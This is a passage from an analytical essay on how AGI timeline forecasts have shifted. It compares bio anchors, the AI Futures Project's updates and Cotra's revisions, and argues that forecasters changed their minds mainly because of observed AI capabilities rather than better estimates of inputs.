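Comparisons with earlier years are rough. The bio anchors model's median in 2020 was 2052, and Hobbhahn's 2022 rerun had a median of 2036. In 2022, those dates were 30 and 14 years away. The central dates for general AI in the table are now about 6 to 24 years away. The gap between the earliest and latest dates is about the same in years or slightly larger, but it has roughly doubled relative to the time remaining.

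But this comparison leaves out the doubters of 2022, such as the forecasters in the institute's tournament, most of whom thought transformative AI unlikely even by 2070. If they are included, the disagreement in 2022 was already enormous. The institute's newer figures are far higher, though some of the difference must come from the change in the question. Someone can expect AI to outperform most professionals and still doubt that it will change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Both the early and the late forecast dates have moved earlier, but there is no clear sign that the gap between them has narrowed.

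Near-term predictions also differ sharply. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6%, using its own, more precise definition. This disagreement will be settled soon, unlike most disagreements about timelines.

Individual forecasters aren't always sure of their own ranges either. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave early 2031 as his median for full automation of AI research, with a 25% chance by mid-2028. After rechecking his numbers, he withdrew part of this and said his views weren't very stable on reflection.

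The AI Futures Project gives the best evidence that anyone has become more certain, because it updates its forecasts of the same event. In August 2026, it reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier and that it was somewhat more confident, thanks to better modelling and evidence.

A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should be expected to reduce the uncertainty. It answered that the uncertainty should fall on average, or else the forecasters were doing something wrong, but that it could easily rise. The forecasters would probably become a little more confident if the new data pointed to earlier dates, but might become less confident if it pointed to later ones, because growth in computation and research staff is likely to slow and each further step would then take more years. Some of the recent gain in confidence may therefore have come from the dates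 moving closer, as it did in Hobbhahn's rerun, and a run of disappointing models could reverse it.

### What changed forecasters' minds

Crox's two changes give the only direct comparison between the effects of research on inputs and of watching AI systems improve. Using measured growth rates moved the forecast date three to six years earlier, and using his judgement of what AI could already do moved it six to eight years earlier. This is one person's rerun of one model, and the split would change with a different estimate of the gap, but it suggests that better estimates of the inputs weren't the main reason for the earlier date, even in a model built around those inputs.

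Recent changes of mind have followed new AI systems even more closely. Short timelines became popular in late 2024 and early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism later in 2025 and a sudden turn in early 2026, when many experts began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. It argues that AI had been getting gradually more useful throughout, which suggests that opinion swung much more than the evidence did.

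Some forecasters were steadier. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe mostly gradual changes in their medians. But within about three months of publishing a new model, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for the year. About a month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that her software engineering predictions already felt much too conservative. She based this on METR's task time horizons, not on a new estimate of a training requirement or a growth rate.

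METR's measurements are research too. The AI Futures Project's original model used them, instead of anchors like Cotra's, to set the effective compute needed for automated coding. But METR studies what AI systems can do, which Cotra had avoided using as a starting point in 2020. Her model had led researchers to study the inputs to AI. Yet by 2026, she and many other forecasters were changing their minds mostly because of AI's capabilities.
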